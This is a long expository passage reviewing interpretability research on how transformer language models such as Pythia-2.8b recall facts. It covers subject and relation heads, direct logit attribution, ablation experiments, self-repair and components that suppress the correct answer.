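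Training produced something similar. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. They then froze the MLP, invented a new set of facts and wrote them into the subject embeddings. The models answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, so the MLP must have learned a general way of selecting answers.

In five pretrained language models, a simple linear calculation could often recover answers from the vector at the subject's last token, and it worked best about 50% to 80% of the way through the network. This fits with subject enrichment, but it shows only that the information is present, and the models might not use it this way.

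### Why training might produce sums

Chughtai and colleagues conjecture that models use additive recall because several shallow circuits, each doing something simple, may be easier for a model than one circuit with many dependent steps. Softmax may also limit the harm when a component raises wrong answers along with the right one. If each contribution in the invented Colosseum example were 5 instead of 2, either component alone would still leave "Italy" just under 50%. Together they would give it 98.7%, with less than 1% each for "Rome" and "Spain". A component can therefore raise wrong answers with little effect on the output, as long as another component separates them from the right one. The evidence for this conjecture at the time came from small models trained on artificial tasks.

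Nichani and colleagues analysed the order in which the parts develop during training, using a simplified attention-only model with many more subjects than relations. The model first learns which answers fit the relation, and only later learns to use the subject. At the intermediate stage, it would name a random capital if asked for the capital of France. In an experiment with 16 subjects, four relations and eight possible answers per relation, the model's error levelled off at the value expected from guessing among the eight answers, then fell to zero. A single head with ordinary softmax attention went through a similar intermediate stage.

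The simplified model can only score each answer by adding separate contributions from the tokens in the prompt. The result therefore shows the order in which training builds the parts of a sum, but it cannot show that training would produce a sum rather than a joint lookup in an MLP.

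## Which components raise the correct answer, and by how much?

Chughtai and colleagues studied how a trained model, Pythia-2.8b, combines a subject with a relation by splitting its answer scores into contributions from individual components. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers write to the last token of every prompt. They measured how much these components raised the correct object's score and which other words' scores they raised. For heads, they also measured which part of the prompt the contribution came from.

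### The prompts

The researchers wrote 106 prompts by hand, although their breakdown by relation adds up to only 93. The prompts cover ten relations, such as "plays the sport of", "has the capital city of" and "is a product by the company of", each with 6 to 15 subjects. They kept a prompt only if the correct object was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually first.

The researchers needed prompts with a single right answer, so existing collections of facts did not suit them. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France", and David Beckham's sport can be "football" or "soccer". They also tried to avoid answers that the model could copy from the prompt, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House, and properties that a name gives away, such as the gender of someone called Michael. This left mostly sports, countries, cities and other clear-cut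 categories.

Each prompt came with two lists of comparison words, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers edited. For "Sydney Opera House is in the country of", the first list contains other words connected with the building, such as "Sydney", "1973" and the name of its architect, Jørn Utzon. The second contains 56 other countries. A component that raises "Australia" together with "Sydney" is probably responding to the building, while one that raises it together with "Peru" and "Norway" is probably responding to the word "country".

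For some prompts, the model's top-ranked words include both wrong answers of the right type, such as other sports, and words connected with the subject. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", it ranked "football" first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. Other prompts don't show this pattern. After "England has the capital city of", "London" came first, but the next capital on the researchers' list, Kuala Lumpur, came 36th, and the highest-ranked word connected with England, "Queen Elizabeth", came 220th. Rankings like the one for Tom Brady can suggest that a model adds up separate contributions, but confirming this requires measuring the components.

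A correct object in the top ten might also be a good guess. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it knows where Lindgren was born or because her name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies of factual recall had used. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on such shortcuts. In 365 cases, the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. Chughtai and colleagues mostly chose famous subjects, so guessing is probably a smaller problem in their set, but their top-ten filter would not have removed correct guesses.

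### Where a head reads from

Direct logit attribution gives one number for each head and each word. Chughtai and colleagues split this number further, using the fact that a head's output is itself a sum. At the last token of the prompt, a head's output is

a = p₁Mx₁ + p₂Mx₂ + … + pₜMxₜ

Here xₖ is the normalised vector at position k, and pₖ is the share of the head's attention that goes to that position. The matrix M is the same at every position and determines what the head copies. Taking the dot product with u, the vocabulary vector for "Italy", and dividing by the final normalisation scale σ splits the head's share of the score in the same way:

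a·u/σ = p₁(Mx₁·u)/σ + p₂(Mx₂·u)/σ + … + pₜ(Mxₜ·u)/σ

Subtracting the average vocabulary vector from u makes the score relative to the average word. The head's subject part is then the sum of the terms for the tokens of "The Colosseum", and its relation part is the sum of the terms for "is in the country of". The remaining terms come from the prefix "Fact:".

Each term depends on how much attention a position receives and what the head copies from it. Suppose a head gives "Colosseum" 60% of its attention and "country" 30%. If the vector it copies from "Colosseum" would raise "Italy" by 2 at full attention, and the one from "country" would raise it by 1, the subject part is 1.2 and the relation part is 0.3. A head could also give most of its attention to a token but copy nothing from it that affects "Italy".

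Chughtai and colleagues averaged both parts over all the prompts with the same relation and sorted the heads by the ratio between them. A head is a subject head if its subject part is more than ten times its relation part, a relation head if its relation part is more than ten times its subject part, and mixed otherwise. The invented head above has a ratio of four, so it would be mixed. Subject heads turn out to attend mostly to the subject, and relation heads mostly to the relation, even though the rule does not use attention weights directly.

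The split shows which position a head copied from, but the information may have originated elsewhere. Because the relation follows the subject, earlier layers can move facts about the Colosseum to the word "country", and a head that reads "country" will then pick them up. The researchers tested for this by stopping every relation token except the last from attending to the subject. In one head, L23H22 (head 22 in layer 23), this moved "Italy" from first to 16th among the top words in the relation part for the Colosseum prompt.

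They repeated the test on 18 combinations of head and prompt and report that the correct object fell by an average of 167 places in the relation part. Almost all of that average comes from one case, in which "India" fell from about 22,600th to about 25,500th. Without it, the average fall is nine places, and the median over all 18 cases is two. The object's rank worsened in 11 cases, stayed the same in four and improved in three. Some information about the subject evidently reaches the relation's tokens, but the amount varies between heads.

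In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) applied the same kind of split to newer models, three from the Llama 3 family and one Qwen3 model, at the point just before each produced an object. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed. The classifiers were correct about 90% of the time when given the complete outputs of individual heads, and about 65% of the time when given only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The subject offers some clues to the relation, since a relation such as having children applies to people but not to buildings, but much of the information about the relation comes from other positions. A classifier can detect information that the model does not use, so this result supports the split without showing how the model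 uses either part.

### Subject heads

A subject head copies facts about the subject to the end of the prompt. To see which facts, Chughtai and colleagues applied each head's matrix to the vector at the subject's last token, as if the head attended only to that token, and listed the words the head raised most. L22H17 gives "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan. L17H2 gives "USA", "America" and "Chicago" for Jordan, "London" and "UK" for Beckham, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.

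Subject heads also add facts that are irrelevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still raises "basketball" considerably. The researchers say such heads "misfire". This would explain why words like "quarterback" and "Rome" can rank high as answers to questions they do not fit.

Subject heads sometimes copy incorrect information. L17H17 gives "Italy" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal, but it gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because of his surname. For the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, L16H12 ranks "Swedish" above "Danish". A model that relied on either head alone would make mistakes, but L17H2 also raises "USA" for Jordan, and other components can outweigh the error.

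The relation also affects how much a few subject heads copy. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. Such a head partly combines the subject with the relation, which a strictly additive model would not need. The researchers found only a handful of examples, all involving countries, and considered them relatively unimportant.

### Relation heads and MLP layers

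Relation heads raise words that suit the question, largely regardless of the subject. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest relation head raised "territory" most, followed by "territories", "countries" and "country". "England" ranked fifth and "France" 11th. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the strongest relation head raised "games" most, with "soccer" sixth and "basketball" 31st. These rankings barely changed from one subject to another in Pythia-2.8b, although some relation heads in the larger Pythia-6.9b preferentially raised the correct answer.

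A head is called a "relation head" for a particular relation, and many heads serve several. L13H31 is an important relation head for both sports and countries. When the researchers ran 10,000 other factual prompts through the model, this head mostly raised words about places, such as "locations", "cities" and "sites". The researchers suggest that it raises sports names because "basketball" can be the start of "basketball stadium". L21H9, a subject head for sports, also raised words for stocks, beer and guns. Altering either head to change one fact would probably affect many unrelated facts.

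The MLP layers at the last token act much like relation heads but affect a wider range of words. Chughtai and colleagues added up the outputs of all these layers. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the total raised "Niger" most, then "Burk" (the beginning of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia". "France" was not among the top 50. As with relation heads, the subject had little effect on which words the MLP layers raised.

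On average, the MLP layers raised the correct object less than they raised other objects of the right type. They can therefore raise "France" relative to the average word while lowering it relative to another country, such as Niger. They favor countries as a group, and other components have to raise France above the other countries. This total includes only the direct contribution of MLP layers at the end of the prompt, not the MLP layers that load facts about the subject at an earlier position. Individual neurons may also be much more selective than the total suggests.

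### A mixed head at work

Mixed heads contribute through both the subject and the relation. In L22H15, which specialises in sports and communication, these two contributions can add up to an answer that one of them would not have produced alone. The table gives the head's contributions on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", measured against the average word. The subject figure for "games" is the total minus the relation part, so it includes any small contribution from the prefix.

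| Word | Subject part | Relation part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The relation part puts "games" ahead of "basketball" by 0.056, but the subject part puts "basketball" ahead by about 0.13. Together they leave "basketball" ahead by 0.073, which would make it only about 8% more likely than "games" if this head were the only influence. The head raises a whole group of sports words by more than 1 but does little to separate them.

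The same reversal happens for the baseball player Mike Trout, where the relation part puts "games" just above "baseball" and the total puts "baseball" first. For Tom Brady, both parts already rank "football" first. This agreement comes partly from subject information that has moved to the relation's tokens, since blocking that movement drops "football" to tenth in the relation part.

Other mixed heads are less helpful. On the Michael Jordan prompt, L17H30 ranks "players" first and "basketball" 35th, and L18H25 ranks "skating" first. L26H8 raises "Rome" and "Italy" for the Colosseum, but for the Taj Mahal its top word is "Paris".

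L26H8 also shows why Chughtai and colleagues call the boundary around mixed heads somewhat arbitrary. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, its subject part for "France" is 1.815 and its relation part is 0.086, a ratio of 21, which is above the cut-off of ten for a subject head. On the Colosseum prompt, the ratio for "Italy" is just under nine. Averaged over the relation, the head counts as mixed, although nearly everything it adds on both prompts comes from the subject. A cut-off of five would move heads like this one to another group and change every figure that depends on the grouping. The distinction between subject heads and relation heads depends less on the cut-off, since a head has to cross both boundaries to move from one group to the other.

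### Shares of the final score

Across all the prompts, the components contributed to the correct object's score in these proportions:

| Group | Share of the score | Share of the ten strongest heads |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 18% | 37% |
| Relation heads | 24% | 33% |
| Mixed heads | 27% | 30% |
| MLP layers | 30% | – |

Among the strongest heads, subject heads are the most common but add the least in total. The mix varies by relation. For "plays the sport of", the ten strongest heads are two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For "is in the country of", they are four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

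Relation heads and MLP layers together supply 54% of the score, but they raise other objects of the same type about as much as the correct one. When the correct answer is "Italy", its lead over "Spain" must therefore come from the subject heads and mixed heads. That is a better reason to consider these heads important than their share of the score.

These shares exclude several suppressive components, which lower the correct object's score. The researchers do not say which ones they excluded or how much those components subtracted. Since the four shares add up to 99%, they seem to be shares of what the remaining components added, and the model's actual score would be lower than that total. For example, if the remaining components added 10 and the excluded ones subtracted 2, the final score would be 8. Subject heads that added 1.8 would then account for 18% of the additions but 22.5% of the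 final score.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured negative contributions in 18 models, counting each MLP neuron and each number in a head's output as a separate component. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's score added up to a median of seven times its net score, so those that raised it must have added up to about eight times the net score. Much of this cancels out when one counts whole heads or adds up all the MLP layers, as Chughtai and colleagues did. Oskin left out the Pythia models because their attention heads and MLP layers process the same input in parallel, so the factor of seven does not apply to them.

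It matters whether the omitted components oppose the answer in particular. Oskin looked for components that specifically lowered a strong rival and found none, because the opposing contributions lowered the rival about as much as any other word. McGrath and colleagues found a more targeted effect in their 7-billion-parameter model. When an attention layer strongly raised the top answer, later MLP layers lowered it, and they lowered it less after the researchers weakened the attention layer. If Pythia's later MLP layers do the same, the 30% share depends on whether those layers were among the omitted components. Whether a component is suppressive can also depend on the token. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a study of factual questions with several correct answers, found that most attention heads raise some tokens and lower others.

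### Removing one group at a time

Chughtai and colleagues measured how much worse the model does without each group of components, which a group's share of the score does not show. They removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured the change in loss, the average of −ln p over the prompts, where p is the probability of the correct object. They left the inputs of later components unchanged because those components tend to compensate for an ordinary ablation. The table shows the increase in loss for four relations.

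| Relation | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

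For sports, a loss of 0.68 corresponds to a typical probability of 51% for the correct object. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution lowers this probability only to 45%, while removing the MLP layers' direct contribution lowers it to 2%. For countries, the typical probability starts at 60% and falls to 21% without the MLP layers' direct contribution, or to less than 2% without the relation heads' contribution. The most damaging removal for one relation can therefore be the least damaging for another.

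The researchers published results for eight of the ten relations, leaving out cities and continents. Removing the MLP layers did the most damage for four relations, the relation heads for two, and the mixed heads and subject heads for one each. Each group was also the least damaging to remove for at least one relation. An overall ranking of the four groups, such as one based on the average shares, would therefore mislead readers about how the model recalls a particular kind of fact.

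Chughtai and colleagues' conclusion that removing any group "significantly harms loss in each case" is too strong for the smallest effects. Removing the relation heads lowers the typical probability of the correct macronutrient only from 20% to 17%, and it is hard to know whether that difference is meaningful with 11 subjects and no margin of error. Most of the other effects are far larger.

This experiment is not fully independent of direct logit attribution, because removing a direct contribution amounts to subtracting a group's attributed score from every word and recalculating the probabilities, apart from any change in the final rescaling. It also captures competition between words. For instance, the MLP layers favour other countries over the correct one, yet removing them more than triples the loss for countries. One likely reason is that heads also raise words such as "Italian", "Rome"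 and "territory", and the MLP layers keep the countries ahead of them. The experiment cannot show how the model would behave if the components were missing, because later components still receive their output.

### Where direct logit attribution can mislead

Direct logit attribution freezes the normalisation scale, a known weakness that caused the 49% average error Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) considers this the mildest of three weaknesses, because the scale is roughly the same for every head in a given run and so doesn't change their ranking. The two it considers more serious are that later heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and that a later MLP layer can convert a head's output into support for the answer that was not visible before.

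*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) shows that direct logit attribution can credit a head for output that later heads remove. In a four-layer transformer, the output of one head in the first layer stayed in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed about 91% of it. Direct logit attribution still gives the first head a large positive share and the later heads large negative ones. Over 30 samples of training text, the first head's shares and the later heads' shares had a correlation of −0.70.

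They then wrote prompts to expose the problem. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they gave that head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it could not have been using the prompt to find the answer.

If a component in Pythia also subtracted what a head had written, that head's share would be inflated, and the subtracting component might be among the suppressive ones that Chughtai and colleagues left out. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers. Pythia's subject heads do well on this test because what they add changes with the subject. Relation heads are harder to check this way because they add much the same words for every subject, so the useful comparison for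 them is between relations.

Direct logit attribution can almost entirely miss components that act only through other components. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides a model into 24 groups of components and ranks their importance for factual recall. The first MLP layer ranks 11th by direct logit attribution but first in a test that swaps outputs between prompts. Its effect in the swap test is 2.5 times smaller when both prompts share a relation, so it seems to carry information about the relation that later components need. The four kinds of component in Pythia are therefore the ones that write the answer at the end, and recall depends on other components too.

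*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that reading such an indirect component through the vocabulary vectors can also produce a plausible but false description of its role. Direct credit favors late components. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, Oskin found that the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the 16 strongest components in the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the 16 strongest in the earlier half.

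How much these weaknesses matter depends on the task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, and found that total effects were only loosely related to direct effects. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its vocabulary readings of GPT-2 against interventions on each component's direct path to the output, and the results differed only in magnitude. This gives some support to the readings of direct contributions, but the comparison did not test indirect ones.

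Oskin's results also support the view that many imprecise contributions add up to a precise answer. Oskin compared the direction of each component's output with the direction that would favour the predicted word, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. A typical contributor scored 0.07 and the strongest 0.16, but the sum of the contributors' outputs scored 0.45. The contributors mostly pointed in different directions, so they were not copies of a single signal. The predictions came from ordinary web text, where a typical contributor raised a grammatical group such as first names or units of measurement. They therefore do not show whether the contributions to a factual answer divide into some based on the subject and others based on the relation.

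## Do the parts act independently of one another?

Two components can raise the probability of different words and still depend on each other. A head that reads the relation may also receive facts about the subject from an earlier head, in which case some of its support for "Italy" comes from the subject. A later component may also change its output when an earlier one is removed. Researchers test for the first kind of dependence by changing the subject and checking whether the relation heads' output changes, and for the second by removing one component and checking whether the others respond.

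### Does a relation head use the subject?

In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads promote nearly the same words whatever the subject. The small differences could still matter if later components used them. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by saving the outputs of the five strongest relation heads on a prompt about one subject and inserting them into a run about another. For example, the model might complete "Tom Brady plays the sport of" with relation head outputs from a prompt about LeBron James. If the model relied on those heads for information about Brady, the swap should make "football" less likely relative to "basketball".

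For sports, patching did not change average performance, measured by either the log probability of the right answer or the gap between the two answers' logits. For countries, the log probability did not fall, but the logit gap shrank slightly. Patching tended to help when the right answer started with a low probability. The researchers suspect that the heads carry some signal about the model's confidence, which the patch also transfers.

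This is good evidence that these relation heads work without the subject, although the country prompts cover only seven subjects and an average can be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The patch also measures a total effect, so later components could have compensated for a real loss. But the heads' direct contributions also barely vary with the subject, which makes a large hidden dependence unlikely.

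The relation also has little effect on some subject heads. L22H17, which copies "basketball", attended to Michael Jordan's name about equally strongly on prompts about sport, country and language. Other subject heads' attention varied with the relation, mostly in ways the researchers could not interpret.

### A relation head that favours the right sport

Pythia-6.9b, a larger model from the same family, separates its inputs less cleanly. Its head L26H6 attends only to the relation, yet it raises the score for "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had attended from the word "sport" back to the player's name and copied facts about the player to the position of that word. L26H6 would then read many sports from that position, with a stronger signal for the correct one.

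They tested this by blocking all attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's tokens. The head L26H6 then promoted the same sports for every player and no longer favoured the correct one. It was still the most important relation head on various sports prompts, which suggests that its contribution came mostly from the relation and that information about the player only adjusted it.

The contributions in Pythia-6.9b still add together, but they are not independent evidence. If the early layers loaded the wrong sport for a player, the subject heads and L26H6 would both raise that sport's score. And if one late subject head were blocked, some information about the player would still flow through the word "sport".

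Chughtai and colleagues name one head and two players, and don't report how much of the correct answer's score arrived by this route, so their finding shows that the dependence exists but not how large it is. Treating the inputs as independent is a reasonable approximation for relation heads in Pythia-2.8b. Current models are far larger than either Pythia model. These experiments give no reason to assume the approximation holds for them, and Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

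### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested independence of response in their 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On each factual prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt. They used 15 replacements because the result of any single one was noisy. They then recalculated how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

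In one example, researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then promoted the answer much more than before. The other attention layers barely changed. The researchers call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew lost heads. The later MLP layers also suppressed the top answer less.

In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that had contributed 2 to the logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.6 when removed. On average, the compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th. Removing the earliest layers did great damage, although they had almost no direct effect on the answer.

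When attention layer 23 of 32 was ablated, the later layers' response was also close to linear in that layer's direct effect, with a straight line explaining 92% of the variance. Nearly all of that response came from MLP layers suppressing less. Later attention layers contributed much more when the ablated layer was earlier.

DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, yet the model still shows such compensation. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation, although an earlier study had suggested it as the cause.

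McGrath and colleagues use two small mathematical models to show that a backup and a brake can look alike under ablation. In an invented example that applies the same idea to the 70% figure, component A adds 2 to the answer, and component B comes later.

| Arrangement | A intact | B intact | Total intact | B after removing A | Total after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
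| B is a brake | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, removing A reduces the answer's support by 0.6 and raises B's contribution by 1.4. The answer keeps most of its support in the backup case but loses all of it in the brake case.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a single attention head is a less drastic change than removing an entire layer, but it did not produce a cleaner pattern in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts, with a million tokens for most of the models. For many heads in later layers, removal did less harm than the head's direct effect would suggest, but how much the model compensated varied greatly from token to token.

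The rest of the model barely compensated for the missing head on some tokens and overcompensated on others, so that the correct next token scored higher without the head. L20H14, a head in Pythia-410M with a significant direct effect, showed no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and how much removing it worsened the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. They identify two mechanisms, one of which is the final rescaling, which enlarges what remains when removing a component shrinks the final vector. They isolated this effect with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no attention head or MLP layer could respond to the loss. Setting that head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping.

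In the other mechanism, neurons in later MLP layers partly cancel what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The researchers call this anti-erasure. It can be concentrated in very few neurons. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the strongest single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied.

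However, the neurons that compensated differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes largely cancelled out, so a short list of compensating neurons does not describe the full response.

Rushing and Nanda also speculate that self-repair may occur because several heads can perform the same function, with later ones contributing only if the vector still lacks the result. When they tripled the output of head L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head contributed less. This fits the idea, but heads with basic functions, such as copying information from the previous token, did not seem to have substitutes.

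### Backup or standing opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They propose that some later components constantly counteract an earlier one, in proportion to its signal. Removing the signal also removes this counteracting effect, which looks like repair. Deleting the signal does not separate this explanation from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two conditions, with the signal and without it. The researchers therefore varied the signal in steps.

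Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the object, and the researchers kept only the pairs that a model judged correctly. They then subtracted the average logit of the wrong verdict from that of the right one ("true" or "false", in several spellings). In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of this difference.

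The researchers then set the core to chosen strengths, or doses. If a is a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner, the dose λ sets the activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. At each dose, the researchers measured what every later unit contributed, by giving the unit the activation it would have on the partner statement and recording how much of the margin disappeared. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in a layer's output. They predicted that its contribution E would follow a straight line:

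E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the unit's contribution regardless of the core, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. A backup that switched on at a threshold would produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

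A neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B shows how a counterweight can look like a backup. Its constant is −0.39 and its slope is −0.40, so it contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and almost exactly 0 at a dose of −1, where the core's signal is reversed. The reversal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.8, but even then it adds almost no support for the right verdict.

The weights provide some further support. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. But alignment predicted a unit's effect in the intact model about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the slope.

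The dose scale may also explain why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, far beyond a full reversal, but a dose of +3 on the false one, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. Replacing the activation with its average, 3, gives a dose of 0 on both, and borrowing an activation from an unrelated prompt could give almost any dose. The same standard ablation can therefore have a different effect on the neuron's signal from one prompt to the next.

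### How far the new account reaches

The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch, but a component with a negative slope does not always oppose the verdict. One direction in a Mistral attention head has a constant of +0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is reversed, as a gradual backup would. Ahmad and colleagues call such mismatched cases hybrids. Most of the largest counterweights do oppose the verdict in the intact model.

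The researchers picked units whose output weights strongly promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them, 52 of 68, cannot be generalized to all components. The responses follow the lines only for doses between +1 and −1, and most level off beyond that range.

Judging a completed statement is also a different task from supplying the missing object. The closest test outside that task used GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This result extends the account to attention heads, but these heads choose between names already in the prompt.

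The account fits the MLP layers in the Hydra effect better than the attention layer. MLP layers that act as counterweights should lower an answer less once its source is removed, and they did. The attention layer raised the answer more after an ablation, which could be because heads that opposed the answer lowered it less or because heads that supported it raised it more. McGrath and colleagues did not divide their layers into heads, so their results don't show which happened.

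The new account still leaves a role for rescaling. For the three units that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change. But they replaced one signal with another instead of deleting it. Replacement does not necessarily shrink the final vector, and they accept that deletions need a separate correction.

The components are not independent under either explanation. A slope of zero would mean that the core had no effect on a unit, and most of the tested units had a nonzero slope. The explanations differ on whether the intact model has spare support for the answer or suppresses the answer.

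### Components that lower the right answer

Some suppression does not depend on any particular fact. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 225 prompts about capital cities, combining 15 countries with 15 wordings. The probability of the right capital rose in the later layers and then dropped sharply at the end of the network.

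They traced the drop to the attention heads and the MLP in the final layer. Most of the heads attended to the first token of the prompt, and many of these copied common tokens such as "and" and the full stop to the final position. The MLP then pushed the vector towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often each occurs in ordinary text. When the researchers restricted the heads to the final position and subtracted the constant part of the MLP's push, the probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

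The researchers suggest that this suppression protects the model from the large training penalty for confident mistakes. They call their account of the final MLP anecdotal because they had the word frequencies needed to test it only for GPT-2 models. Their two remedies also worked in other models, but this is stronger evidence for the suppression than for their explanation of it.

Common words gain most from this suppression. GPT-2 Small often continues "The capital of France is" with a safe word such as "not", and the final layer makes such words more likely relative to "Paris". The layer can therefore lower the probability of "Paris" considerably without favouring "Rome" over it, so measuring only the gap between two capitals would miss most of the effect.

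A component that lowers the correct answer's score can be acting mainly on another word. Lv and colleagues found two attention heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that lowered the correct capital's score. When they removed the information about the country from these heads' outputs, the capital's probability rose only slightly. The heads seemed mainly to suppress the country's name, which competes with the capital in the later layers.

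In Pythia, a neuron that suppresses the answer by cancelling part of what one subject head adds would inflate that head's share. Suppression from a constant push towards common words does not distort any one head's share, because it lowers the answer's score whichever head supplied it.

### What an ablation can measure

Ablation measures the effect of removing a component, which is what matters to someone who intends to remove it, but it can rank components' contributions in the wrong order. If one head adds 3 and later components restore 80% of the loss when it is removed, the net loss is only 0.6. Removing a head that adds 1, with no compensation, causes a larger loss. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation.

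Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only sort components into important and unimportant. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to rank near the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. Borderline components may be misclassified, and on a narrow set of prompts other components can compensate fully for the one removed. A large ablation effect is therefore more informative than a small one, although it can still include damage to other components that relied on the missing one.

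Chughtai and colleagues held later components fixed when they removed the four groups' direct contributions, which prevented those components from compensating. But finding out what the model could do without a group requires removing components together as well as separately. In the invented example with components A and B, if B is a backup, removing only B leaves the score at 2, while removing B after A lowers the score by a further 1.4. If B is a brake, removing only B raises the score from 0.6 to 2, while removing B after A changes nothing. Chughtai and colleagues removed one group at a time, so their experiment cannot show whether the groups in Pythia-2.8b would compensate for one another's removal.

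## How many layers does a fact need, and can others take their place?

Subject heads can copy only what earlier layers have loaded at the subject's tokens. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers do most of this loading. But they silenced ten layers at a time, so their experiment could not show how many of the ten a particular fact needs.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the neurons of Pythia-2.8b get from an athlete's name to a sport. Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads and relation heads in the same model. *Fact Finding* used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Athletes' names suit the purpose because neither the first name nor the surname is enough to determine the sport.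 The model has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without doing the same for someone called Michael Duncan.

The researchers describe three stages. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 gather the tokens of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear formula can extract the sport. From the middle layers onwards, a few attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

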